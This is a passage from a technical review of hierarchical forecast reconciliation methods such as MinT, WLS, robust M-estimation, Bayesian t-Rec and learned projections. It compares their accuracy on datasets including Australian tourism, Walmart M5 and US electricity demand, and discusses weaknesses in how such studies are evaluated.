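MinT performed well in the small hierarchy, even with very short histories. In the large one, it raised the bottom-level error by 7.5% with exponential smoothing and 10.5% with ARIMA. WLS and the iterative method both avoided this increase and were within one percentage point of each other, so most of the iterative method's advantage over MinT there comes from leaving out correlations that cannot be estimated reliably from short histories.

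The iterative method did worse than MinT on seasonal data, where the base models had too little history to find the seasonal pattern. It also usually did worse than MinT when the base forecasts came from Gaussian process regression, the least accurate base model in most of the simulations. Steinmeister and Pauly suspect that passing adjustments back and forth makes unusually large errors more harmful.

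The semiconductor data partly reversed this pattern. Over 68 monthly forecasts from 2018 to 2023, MinT reduced the average error by 1.9% with ARIMA and 4.9% with exponential smoothing. The iterative method raised it by 3.6% with ARIMA and lowered it by 3.3% with exponential smoothing. With Gaussian process regression, the iterative method reduced the error by 6.0%, against MinT's 1.4%, and improved the forecasts at all six levels. That combination also had the lowest average error, 292 million dollars. But this figure covers only cases where the passes converged, and they can fail to converge when the families' matrices contain correlations.

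### The worst case over a range of matrices

Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, do not rely on a single estimate of $W$. They choose the $G$ that does best on past data if the inverse of $W$ turns out to be the most unfavourable matrix within a range:

$$\min_G \max_{M} \sum_t (y_t - SG\hat{y}_t)'\,M\,(y_t - SG\hat{y}_t).$$

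Each entry of $M$, which stands for $W^{-1}$, must lie between a lower and an upper limit. The method sets these limits by redrawing the past periods at random 5,000 times, estimating and shrinking the inverse each time, and measuring how much each entry varies. The limits cover between the middle 50% and all of that range, using whichever share performs best on the last tenth of the history.

The table shows root mean squared errors relative to the base forecasts, which came from Prophet, Meta's forecasting software:

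| Data | Series | Past periods | Top, MinT | Top, worst-case | Bottom, MinT | Bottom, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian births | 10 | 516 months | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Walmart sales | 14 | 261 weeks | 0.967 | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.751 |
| Swiss electricity | 31 | 353 days | 1.050 | 0.946 | 1.021 | 1.013 |
| Australian tourism | 35 | 68 quarters | 0.698 | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.844 |

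The worst-case method beat MinT by 14% to 16% at every level of the Walmart data. On the tourism data, it was better for the national total but much worse for states and zones. For individual Swiss electricity meters, it was slightly worse than the base forecasts. Each dataset had only one test period, which lasted 19 days for the Swiss data.

These results probably have little to do with uncertainty about $W$. Aikawa and colleagues' formulation does not require $GS = I$, the condition for a projection. Without that condition, the same matrix gives the smallest weighted error for every possible $M$, provided that the actual values add up. It comes from the unpenalised regression behind empirical risk minimisation. Since this matrix is also best for the worst $M$, in theory the limits have no effect on the answer.

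The results in the table fit this reading, since the regression did well with 261 weeks of data for 14 series and poorly with 68 quarters for 35 series. Aikawa and colleagues suggest instead that the estimated matrix for tourism was already close to the true one, so extra caution only did harm. That seems unlikely, since the matrix has 630 distinct entries. The method also takes tens of seconds even for these small hierarchies, and they consider it impractical for very large ones.

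### Limiting the pull of outlying forecasts

Even with a good $W$, a single bad forecast can distort the others. MinT minimizes the squared changes to the forecasts, which penalizes one large change much more than several small ones, so it spreads a large error over many series. Suppose the four-store firm's forecasts are 110 for the total, 60 and 50 for regions A and B, and 38, 22, 34 and 16 for the stores. These add up, but someone mistypes region B's forecast as 70. OLS then changes the forecasts to 115.7 for the total, 56.2 for region A and 59.5 for region B, and alters all four store forecasts.

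Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, let the forecaster choose a different cost for changes. With absolute changes, the cheapest solution moves region B back to 50 and leaves everything else alone. Huber's cost, a compromise, squares small changes and treats large ones like absolute changes. In general form, the forecaster minimises

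$$\sum_i \rho\big(|\tilde{y}^*_i - \hat{y}^*_i|\big)$$

subject to the adding-up rules. The asterisk means that the forecasts have been multiplied by $W^{-1/2}$, which puts them on a common scale, and $\rho$ is the chosen cost. A computer solves this by repeating a MinT-like adjustment. After each round it raises the assumed error variance of the series that changed most, so those series absorb more of the discrepancy in the next round.

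The method can identify a bad forecast only if that forecast appears in several adding-up rules. In the firm with just a total and two regions, every way of splitting a discrepancy of 10 gives absolute changes that sum to 10, so the data can't identify which forecast is wrong.

Wang and colleagues simulated 13 series over 180 periods, with frequent extreme errors in three of the nine bottom series. A robust method that minimizes absolute changes to the base forecasts, with equal weights, reduced the average error over 12 periods by 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on how extreme the errors were. MinT with a shrunk covariance matrix reduced it by 0.8% to 2.4%, so the robust method had only a small advantage even in data designed to show it. With normal errors, the two were about equal over 12 periods, but MinT was better one period ahead.

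The tourism results were clearer. The table shows the change in root mean squared error for 105 monthly series, with exponential smoothing as the base model, in percent:

| Horizon and method | Australia | States | Zones | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, MinT with shrunk matrix | −6.3 | −9.1 | −8.0 | −11.4 |
| 1 month, absolute changes | −1.6 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −5.0 |
| 1–12 months, MinT with shrunk matrix | +7.1 | +10.7 | +6.8 | −0.1 |
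| 1–12 months, WLS | −1.3 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| 1–12 months, absolute changes | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −5.1 |

MinT was by far the best one month ahead, the horizon its weights were estimated for. Over the full year it made the forecasts worse at three of the four levels, probably because those weights did not suit longer horizons. Absolute changes with equal weights improved every level at both horizons. MinT's advantage at one month may not be reliable, though, because Nguyen and colleagues found that it made the national forecast worse at that horizon in a longer version of these data.

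The robust penalty on absolute changes works badly with more elaborate weights. It more than doubled the error at every level over the year when used with the shrunk matrix. With variance weights, it gave almost exactly the bottom-up forecasts. Totals have larger errors than their parts, so these weights penalize changes to totals less, and the method left the regional forecasts unchanged and adjusted everything above them.

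### Intervals that allow for an uncertain W

A forecaster who treats an estimated $W$ as exact will also be overconfident. Carrara and colleagues' Bayesian method, t-Rec, starts from a prior distribution over possible covariance matrices, centred on the error covariance of a simple method that repeats the last value or the value from a season earlier. It updates this prior with the past errors of the actual models, then averages the forecasts over the updated distribution. The result is a t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but gives extreme outcomes more probability.

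Unlike MinT's intervals, these widen when the base forecasts disagree strongly. If $N$ is the number of past periods, including the weight of the prior, $V$ the estimated variance of the discrepancy and $d$ the current discrepancy, the width for the two-region firm is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{d^2}{NV}}.$$

With $V = 16$ and the equivalent of 24 months of records, a discrepancy of 10 widens the interval by 12% and a discrepancy of 20 widens it by 43%. With 240 months, a discrepancy of 20 widens it by 5%, because a longer record reduces the uncertainty about $W$.

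Carrara and colleagues tested one-step forecasts on overnight stays in 26 Swiss cantons and on monthly and quarterly Australian tourism. t-Rec's point forecasts were about as accurate as MinT's, but its intervals were more reliable. For Switzerland, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 88% with t-Rec and 83% with MinT. With only 25 quarters of Australian data, the figures were 91% and 86%. Using the single most probable $W$ from the same Bayesian calculation gave the worst intervals of the variants they tried, so the gain comes from allowing for uncertainty in $W$, not from estimating it better.

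The extra computation took less than half a second for the largest hierarchy. The method assumes normally distributed errors, and Carrara and colleagues avoided the more detailed Swiss series because those series contain many zeros. They also warn that the prior may be poor for series with several seasonal patterns.

### Leaving poor forecasts out

A forecaster may also know, or suspect, that some base forecasts are not worth using. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, by Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya, sets the columns of $G$ for such forecasts to zero. The series still gets a reconciled forecast, because $S$ adds it up from its parts. One version of the method minimises

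$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - SG\hat{y})'\,W^{-1}(\hat{y} - SG\hat{y}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of nonzero columns of } G)$$

subject to $GS = I$, with a further small penalty on large weights. Another version replaces the count with a lasso-type penalty, which shrinks whole columns to zero and is easier to compute. For a firm with four stores and structural weights, dropping region A's forecast raises the weight of store 1's own forecast from 0.71 to 0.86 and that of the total's forecast from 0.08 to 0.14.

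The remaining forecasts must be enough to work out all the others, so the method must keep at least as many forecasts as there are bottom-level series. In the Australian unemployment data, which Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya also use, it can therefore drop at most 15 of 63 forecasts.

In their first simulation, they spoiled the base forecasts of one series in a hierarchy of seven. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error over 16 quarters, in percent:

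| Method | Region A's forecasts spoiled | Total's forecasts spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| OLS with selection by count | −15.0 | −4.5 |
| OLS with lasso selection | −14.9 | −19.2 |
| WLS | −14.4 | −19.2 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | −15.3 | −19.8 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix, with lasso selection | −15.3 | −19.8 |
| Bottom-up | −15.3 | −19.8 |

Selection greatly improved OLS, which otherwise gave the spoiled forecast the same weight as the good ones, although selecting by count often failed to remove a bad total. It didn't help MinT, which already gave the spoiled forecast almost no weight because that forecast had large past errors. In a second simulation with slightly biased forecasts, MinT with the sample matrix had the same errors with and without selection at every correlation tested. Selection is therefore most useful when the weights don't come from past errors. Bottom-up was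 as accurate as any other method in the first simulation, but only because none of the spoiled forecasts were at the bottom level.

### Matching the weights to the data

Equal weights suit a new hierarchy or one whose models have just changed, because no useful error records exist yet. They work best when the series have errors of similar size and no forecast is badly wrong. If the totals are much larger than their parts, structural weights are a better choice.

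Variance weights need only one number per series. They suit hierarchies with many more series than past periods, like the simulated one with 511 series, where they reduced the error by about 3% while MinT increased it. They are also reasonable for long horizons, where one-step correlations may no longer hold.

A shrunk covariance matrix is worth estimating when errors are strongly correlated and the number of past periods is at least close to the number of series. In the tourism test, with at least 96 months of data for 105 series, it gave the largest gains one month ahead. The past errors should come from forecasts at the horizon the planner needs. If the series have histories of different lengths, the iterative method can use more of the data.

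Minimizing absolute changes with equal weights suits hierarchies with several levels in which a few forecasts are occasionally far off for reasons that past errors don't show, such as typing errors. If a forecast is regularly far off, its error variance will be high, and ordinary WLS or MinT will reduce its weight. Steinmeister and Pauly recommend choosing the method by cross-validation when the history is long enough, and the tourism results show that a forecaster should do this separately for each horizon.

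## What comparisons across datasets show

Most of the experiments so far tested one idea on one or two hierarchies. Studies that run several methods on several hierarchies can show whether a result holds on other hierarchies, but most use the same few public datasets.

### The datasets that researchers reuse

| Dataset | Series | Bottom-level series | Levels | History | Error of a seasonal naive forecast |
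|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tourism, quarterly | 89 | 56 | 4 | 36 quarters | 15% |
| Australian tourism, monthly | 555 | 304 | 4 and 5 (two trees) | 228 months | 29% |
| Australian labour force | 57 | 32 | 4 | months, 1978–2020 | 3% |
| San Francisco traffic | 207 | 200 | 4 | 366 days | 13% |
| Wikipedia page views | 199 | 150 | 5 | 366 days | 26% |
| Walmart sales (M5) | 42,840 | 30,490 | 12 | days, 2011–2016 | – |
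| US electricity demand | 67 | 53 | 3 | hours, 2021–2024 | – |

The last column gives the error of a forecast that repeats the values from one season earlier, as a percentage of the actual values. This error is a rough measure of noise. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* (Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports it for the first five datasets. Employment changes slowly, so almost any method forecasts it well. The traffic data, which record how busy 200 road lanes are, follow a weekly pattern. Wikipedia views jump whenever an article is in the news.

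The Walmart data cover 3,049 items in ten stores in three states, and include prices and event days. In the test periods used in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026), an item in a store sold nothing on 56% of days. The electricity data come from a master's thesis, *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting for Electricity Demand* (Kiriakidou, 2025). They cover 53 balancing authorities grouped into 13 regions. A balancing authority is an organisation that matches electricity supply to demand in its area.

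Researchers have used at least eight versions of the "Australian tourism" dataset, ranging from 35 to 555 series and covering different periods and groupings. Carrara and colleagues use both a monthly version with 105 series and a quarterly one with 84. Errors on one version therefore aren't comparable with errors on another.

### Learning the projection along with the forecasts

Rangapuram and colleagues trained a neural network with the OLS projection built in. Tsiourvas and colleagues keep that design but let the network learn the projection too, in one of two ways. The first learns a matrix of weights $M$ in

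$$G = (S'MS)^{-1}S'M,$$

where $M$ takes the place of $W^{-1}$ in MinT. The second learns every entry of $G$ directly and adds a heavy penalty whenever $GS$ differs from $I$. With a large enough penalty, the learned matrices met the condition almost exactly.

They describe the second way as more flexible, but in principle the two cover exactly the same projections. For any $G$ with $GS = I$, setting

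$$M = G'G + (I - SG)'(I - SG)$$

makes the first formula return that $G$. Any difference in accuracy must come from how training searches for the matrix.

In one example of a learned projection, two series must be equal. Their true value is 1, and the forecasts are 2 and 3. OLS averages the forecasts to 2.5, while weights of 2 and −1 give the true value, 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. Such weights make sense if the second forecast's error is usually about twice the first's, and MinT would find them from past errors that showed this pattern.

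The experiment used two published neural networks, TimesNet and Autoformer. The table gives the root mean squared error of the unadjusted forecasts and the percentage change in that error with each method. The last column gives the results for the second version of the learned projection.

| Data and network | Unadjusted | Bottom-up | WLS | MinT, shrunk matrix | OLS inside training | Learned projection |
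|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, TimesNet | 11.32 | −6.5 | −3.3 | −2.9 | −7.2 | −10.6 |
| Labour, Autoformer | 27.43 | −10.6 | −10.3 | −7.1 | −9.1 | −19.9 |
| Traffic, TimesNet | 2.21 | +7.7 | +7.2 | +6.3 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| Traffic, Autoformer | 1.11 | −4.5 | −28.8 | −26.1 | −32.4 | −36.0 |
| Wikipedia, TimesNet | 619.12 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia, Autoformer | 643.02 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
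| Tourism, quarterly, TimesNet | 419.15 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Tourism, quarterly, Autoformer | 425.05 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +2.0 | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Tourism, monthly, TimesNet | 113.75 | +12.6 | −1.2 | +3.2 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Tourism, monthly, Autoformer | 129.28 | −1.9 | −5.4 | −1.5 | −5.9 | −10.9 |

The learned projection lowered the error in all ten rows, while MinT lowered it in five and raised it in five. Learning the projection reduced the error by 0.6% to 12% compared with using the fixed OLS projection inside training. Dropping the condition $GS = I$ raised the error in every row, which supports the earlier argument that the condition stabilises the estimates.

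The individual differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the labour data, TimesNet had an error of 10.12 with the learned projection and 10.51 with the fixed one, but each figure varied by about 1.4 from run to run. The learned projection had the lower error in all ten rows, which is stronger evidence than any single row, though the rows share data. The ten training runs differ only in their random starting points, and they all forecast the same final stretch of history, which is one day for traffic and Wikipedia.

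Two of the largest gains also started from weak forecasts. On the labour data, repeating the last month's figure gave an error of 22.73. Autoformer's unadjusted forecasts were worse than that, and the learned projection only just beat it, at 21.96. On the traffic data, repeating last week's values and correcting them with a regression gave an error of 1.29, far below any TimesNet result.

Tsiourvas and colleagues also report the largest singular value of $SG$ for the learned projections; for OLS it is 1. They associate large values with datasets that are hard to predict, but their values for Autoformer instead rise with the number of series in the hierarchy: 3.5 with 57 series, 5.0 with 89, 8.1 with 199, 10.6 with 207 and 12.6 with 555. By Wickramasuriya's bound, an adjustment with a value of 12.6 could, in the worst case, multiply the sum of squared errors by 158. Good average accuracy in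 one test period is weak evidence that this risk is small.

Because the study gives one error for each dataset, it can't show whether any level lost accuracy.

### Choosing a method from the features of the series

If no method always wins, a forecaster could try to predict which one will win. Abolghasemi, Hyndman and colleagues (2020), in *Model selection in reconciling hierarchical time series*, do this with the 55 breakfast products that Spiliotis and colleagues also used. The procedure has four steps:

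1. Forecast past four-week periods for every series, then make the forecasts coherent by bottom-up, top-down with historical shares, and MinT.
2. Record which of the three had the smallest error for that product in that period.
3. Describe the series by 32 features, such as trend, seasonality and sudden changes in variance, averaged over each level.
4. Train XGBoost to predict the best method from the features, and use its choice for the next four weeks.

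The training data contained 770 examples. The table gives the MASE over the last 36 weeks:

| Method | Total | Retailers | Distribution centres | All 15 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 0.502 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| Top-down | 0.435 | 0.987 | 0.907 | 0.885 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | 0.455 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.817 |
| Chosen by features | 0.466 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.802 |

Choosing the method reduced the average error by 2% compared with always using MinT. The top-down row shows the base error for the total, and the bottom-up row shows the base error for the distribution centres. Compared with these base errors, the chosen method's error was 3% lower for the distribution centres but 7% higher for the total. The training target was the average error over all 15 series, twelve of which are distribution centres. A firm that cares about the total could train on the total's error instead.

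The classifier's choices were only a little better than guesses. Over 495 choices, MinT was the best method 188 times, bottom-up 183 times and top-down 124 times. The classifier was right 55% of the time when it chose bottom-up, 42% when it chose MinT and only 22% when it chose top-down, which was best in 25% of all cases. The gain probably comes from recognising products for which bottom-up works well.

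The features the classifier used most were measures of non-linearity at all three levels. Abolghasemi and colleagues link these to promotions, which cause sharp spikes in sales. The ranking is based on how often the classifier used each feature, so it doesn't show which method suits products with many promotions.

### What the Walmart data show about adding up

The M5 contest scored entries by adding up their forecasts for single items in single stores, so every entry was a bottom-up forecast. The leading entries used decision trees such as LightGBM. The contest shows that bottom-up forecasts can be very accurate when the bottom-level model is good, but it did not compare them with reconciled forecasts.

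To score forecasts, the M5 competition scales each series' error by that of a naive forecast, weights the series within a level by their dollar sales, and gives each of the twelve levels the same weight. Nine of those levels contain only 154 series between them, so these series carry three quarters of the total weight.

Iyer and Dabbeeru compared the approaches on nine retail datasets: M5, six product categories from Dominick's (a former Chicago supermarket chain), breakfast foods in 77 stores, and Favorita (an Ecuadorian grocery chain). Their LightGBM models forecast items in single stores, using planned promotions and, where recorded, prices. They also forecast every level with exponential smoothing, which uses only each series' own past, and reconciled the results in several ways. Finally, they combined LightGBM forecasts at the bottom level with exponential smoothing forecasts at the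 levels above, using WLS to reconcile the two. The table shows the M5 score, where lower is better. TimesFM is a pretrained model, discussed below.

| Data | LightGBM, added up | LightGBM and smoothing, reconciled | Smoothing at all levels, best reconciliation | TimesFM with promotions, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.501 |
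| Breakfast foods | 0.494 | 0.466 | 0.693 | 0.482 |
| Analgesics | 0.702 | 0.933 | 0.836 | 0.723 |
| Bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.673 |
| Cheese | 0.532 | 1.215 | 0.742 | 0.612 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.338 | 0.474 | 0.549 | 0.476 |
| Soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.907 | 0.617 | 0.770 |
| Snacks | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.855 |

Adding the higher-level forecasts made LightGBM worse on eight of the nine datasets. Its error rose by 17% on M5 and more than doubled on cheese. A neural network trained for the same task got worse on all nine. The smoothing models had no information about upcoming promotions, so their totals pulled the store forecasts, which did have it, toward ordinary sales. WLS should limit such damage by giving poor forecasts little weight, so the error variances were probably misleading.

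Upper-level forecasts were still valuable for soft drinks and snacks, where reconciled smoothing beat LightGBM because it predicted the large totals more accurately. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test LightGBM models trained for each level and then reconciled. Sprangers and colleagues did, using the M5 data, and found that a single bottom-up model trained on errors at every level was more accurate than MinT at all the higher levels.

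Adding up forecasts also adds up small errors in the same direction, so a bias that is hardly visible on one day can become large over 28. On M5, LightGBM's average score for single days at store level and above was 0.634, slightly better than the neural network's 0.660. But when Iyer and Dabbeeru added up the four weeks and scored the sum over all levels, LightGBM's error was 0.953 and the neural network's was 0.598.

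New items cause such a bias. One test left a fifth of the items out of training, and LightGBM's forecasts for those M5 items came to 84% of their actual sales. The shortfall carries into every total. Removing item identity from the inputs raised the forecasts to 97% of actual sales, but slightly worsened forecasts for the same items when the model did train on them.

### The American electricity grid

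Kiriakidou gives errors for every level and for the base forecasts, which few of these comparisons do. The base forecasts came from exponential smoothing or ARIMA, fitted to each series separately. The table shows the mean absolute error in megawatts with exponential smoothing, and the MASE for the balancing authorities:

| Method | Total | 13 regions | 53 authorities | MASE, authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
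| Base forecasts | 15,356 | 1,804 | 469.9 | 0.97 |
| Bottom-up | 15,457 | 1,793 | 469.9 | 0.97 |
| Top-down | 15,356 | 1,804 | 472.0 | 0.99 |
| Middle-out | 15,540 | 1,804 | 472.4 | 0.98 |
| OLS | 15,341 | 1,812 | 479.3 | 1.52 |
| WLS, error variances | 15,445 | 1,794 | 470.1 | 0.97 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | 15,614 | 1,783 | 467.0 | 0.97 |
| Regression on all forecasts | 19,045 | 2,547 | 728.0 | 2.27 |

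Apart from the regression, no method changed the absolute error at any level by more than 2%. MinT reduced the error by about 1% at the two lower levels and increased it by 1.7% for the total. The base forecasts almost added up already, so there was little to correct. Six of the 13 regions also consist of a single authority, so their regional series duplicate the authority's series and add no information. A method such as WLS still treats the two identical forecasts as separate evidence.

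OLS raised the authorities' error by 2% in megawatts but by 57% on the MASE. OLS ignores the size of each series, so an adjustment too small to matter for the whole mid-Atlantic grid is enormous for the city of Homestead in Florida. Errors at small authorities like Homestead barely affect the average in megawatts because the large authorities dominate it.

With ARIMA, some of the authorities' forecasts failed completely, and the average error at that level was 3.7 million megawatts. Bottom-up added these forecasts together, giving the national total an error of 195 million. MinT also spread the failure, raising the regions' error from 1,807 to 24 million. Its weights are based on past errors, and a model that fitted the past well can still produce absurd forecasts. Middle-out kept the sound regional forecasts and split them among the authorities. That reduced the authorities' error to 612,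 still 30% above exponential smoothing, and made the national total 4% more accurate than the direct ARIMA forecast. Keeping a trusted level fixed was the only protection here that worked at every level, though checking for absurd forecasts would have been simpler.

The thesis also replaces the 13 regions with eight groups of authorities whose demand moves similarly from week to week. With these groups, MinT's error for the authorities fell from 467.0 to 462.6, about 1%. The data used to form the groups included the months used to test the forecasts, so the true gain may be smaller.

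### Forecasts from pretrained models

A pretrained model learns from a large collection of time series and then forecasts new ones without further training. Such models could replace the smoothing and ARIMA models that supply most base forecasts.

In the retail comparison, Iyer and Dabbeeru gave Google's TimesFM each item's history and added up its forecasts. Without promotion data, it beat the best reconciled smoothing forecasts on six of the nine datasets, in some cases by 3% or less. With promotion data, it again beat them on six, by wider margins. On M5 it did worse than reconciled smoothing either way, and LightGBM's error was about 30% lower. With promotion data, TimesFM beat LightGBM only for the breakfast foods. A model trained on the retailer's own data is therefore still the stronger choice where sales are mostly zero.

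*Chronos-2* (2026) tests a pretrained model that can process several related series together, without information about which series add up to which. On both quarterly and monthly Australian tourism data, its forecasts came much closer to adding up when it processed all the series together than when it processed each one alone. This supports the view of Nguyen and colleagues that forecasts fail to add up partly because they use different information. However, sharing information did not make the forecasts add up exactly.

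To remove the rest, the researchers added up the bottom-level forecasts. The result had a lower error than smoothing, ARIMA, and Rangapuram and colleagues' projection network on both datasets. The projection network is a weak benchmark for tourism, though, because it did worse at the national level than unadjusted ARIMA forecasts in the comparison by Négiar and colleagues.

### Gains and losses by level

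Five hierarchies have published errors for both base forecasts and MinT at several levels. The table shows the percentage change in error relative to the base forecasts, using mean absolute error for electricity, MASE for the breakfast products, mean squared error for tourism, and root mean squared error for unemployment and Walmart. The tourism figures are Nguyen and colleagues' results with exponential smoothing. The unemployment figures come from Li and colleagues, and the Walmart figures, which cover six of the twelve levels, come from Sprangers and colleagues. Top-down represents methods that protect the total.

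| Dataset | Level | MinT | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity | Total | +1.7 | 0 |
| | Regions | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| | Authorities | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Breakfast products | Total | +4.6 | 0 |
| | Distribution centres | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| Australian tourism | Australia | +10.4 | – |
| | States | +2.3 | – |
| | Zones | −3.2 | – |
| | Regions | −3.2 | – |
| Australian unemployment | Total | +28.7 | – |
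| | Duration | −23.2 | – |
| | State | −5.2 | – |
| | Duration by state | −10.4 | – |
| Walmart sales | Grand total | −19.0 | – |
| | States | −14.0 | – |
| | Stores | −14.6 | – |
| | Categories | −1.4 | – |
| | Departments | −20.1 | – |
| | Products | 0.0 | – |

MinT improved accuracy at 12 of the 19 levels, worsened it at 5 and changed it by less than 1% at the other 2. Four of the five losses were in the total, which became less accurate in every dataset except Walmart's. The bottom level did not become less accurate in any dataset.

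This fits the earlier result that an accurate forecast reconciled with inaccurate ones can improve only a little but get much worse. Walmart is the exception because the model for its grand total was weak.

The top-down method prevented a loss of accuracy in the total but improved none of the five levels, leaving four unchanged and making the fifth less accurate. More selective protection can do better. When the Chinese retailer forecast promotions, holding the forecasts for chosen groups of items fixed left no group less accurate than before.

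The table probably overstates how well MinT performs at the lower levels, because all five hierarchies have either few series or long histories. With short records, MinT raised the bottom-level error in the simulated hierarchy of 511 series, and over 12 months it raised the error at three of four tourism levels in the test of robust methods.

#### What goes with a gain

Reconciliation changes accuracy more, for better or worse, when the original forecasts are further from adding up. The exponential smoothing forecasts for the electricity data nearly added up, and reconciling them barely changed their accuracy. *The Nixtlaverse* reports a similarly small change for a set of M5 forecasts whose totals were nearly unbiased. It concludes more generally that reconciliation "redistributes error rather than consistently reducing it".

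Poor base forecasts leave more room for improvement but don't guarantee it. In the comparison by Tsiourvas and colleagues, the less accurate of the two networks gained more from the learned projection on three datasets and less on the other two. On the traffic data, Autoformer had half of TimesNet's error but gained eleven times as much. Where the poor forecasts are matters more. If only a few are poor and their past errors show it, the weights can shift toward the good ones. If the errors appear without warning, as with ARIMA on the electricity grid, the adjustment spreads them to other forecasts.

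Forecasts for the upper levels help when they contain information that the lower ones lack. In the retail data, smoothing models for the totals did not include the promotion plans and mostly made the forecasts worse. For soft drinks and snacks, however, they captured the movements of the large totals better than the sum of the item forecasts did. A forecaster can check this in advance by comparing, on past data, the accuracy of the direct forecast of a total with that of the summed lower-level forecasts. If the sum is far more accurate, the direct forecast adds little unless its errors are of a very different kind.

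### Weaknesses of the comparisons

Researchers have tried so many methods on the tourism, traffic and Wikipedia data that some will look good there by chance. Pretrained models may also look good because they learned from the test data. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) reports that MOIRAI was trained on 76% of the datasets in one evaluation. TimesFM had the least overlap of the models checked, with two datasets.

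Nguyen and colleagues point out that the base models in almost all published tests use only one series at a time. Reconciliation can then recover information those models leave unused, so a firm with better base models should expect smaller gains from reconciliation than the literature suggests.

The way errors are averaged can also change which method ranks first. The root mean squared error that Tsiourvas and colleagues use depends mostly on the largest series. Abolghasemi and colleagues describe their overall figure as an average of the three levels, but the numbers match an average over the 15 series, which gives the total one fifteenth of the weight. With equal weight for each level, the advantage of choosing the method over always using MinT shrinks from 1.8% to 1.4%.

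Few of the studies test whether the differences they find could be due to chance. Abolghasemi and colleagues do, and find that their method ranks significantly better than the three alternatives. But their test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats 7,425 errors as independent, when some of the 15 series for each product are sums of others. Repeated test periods are a partial remedy, and Carrara and colleagues use 100 for each monthly dataset.

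Iyer and Dabbeeru show how misleading a single test period can be. They tuned their models on one set of periods and checked them on the next. The correlation between the improvements in the first set and those in the next period was 0.29 for the neural network and 0.05 for LightGBM. The average of the two models had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons on the main test periods, but on only three of eight datasets when tested on later data.
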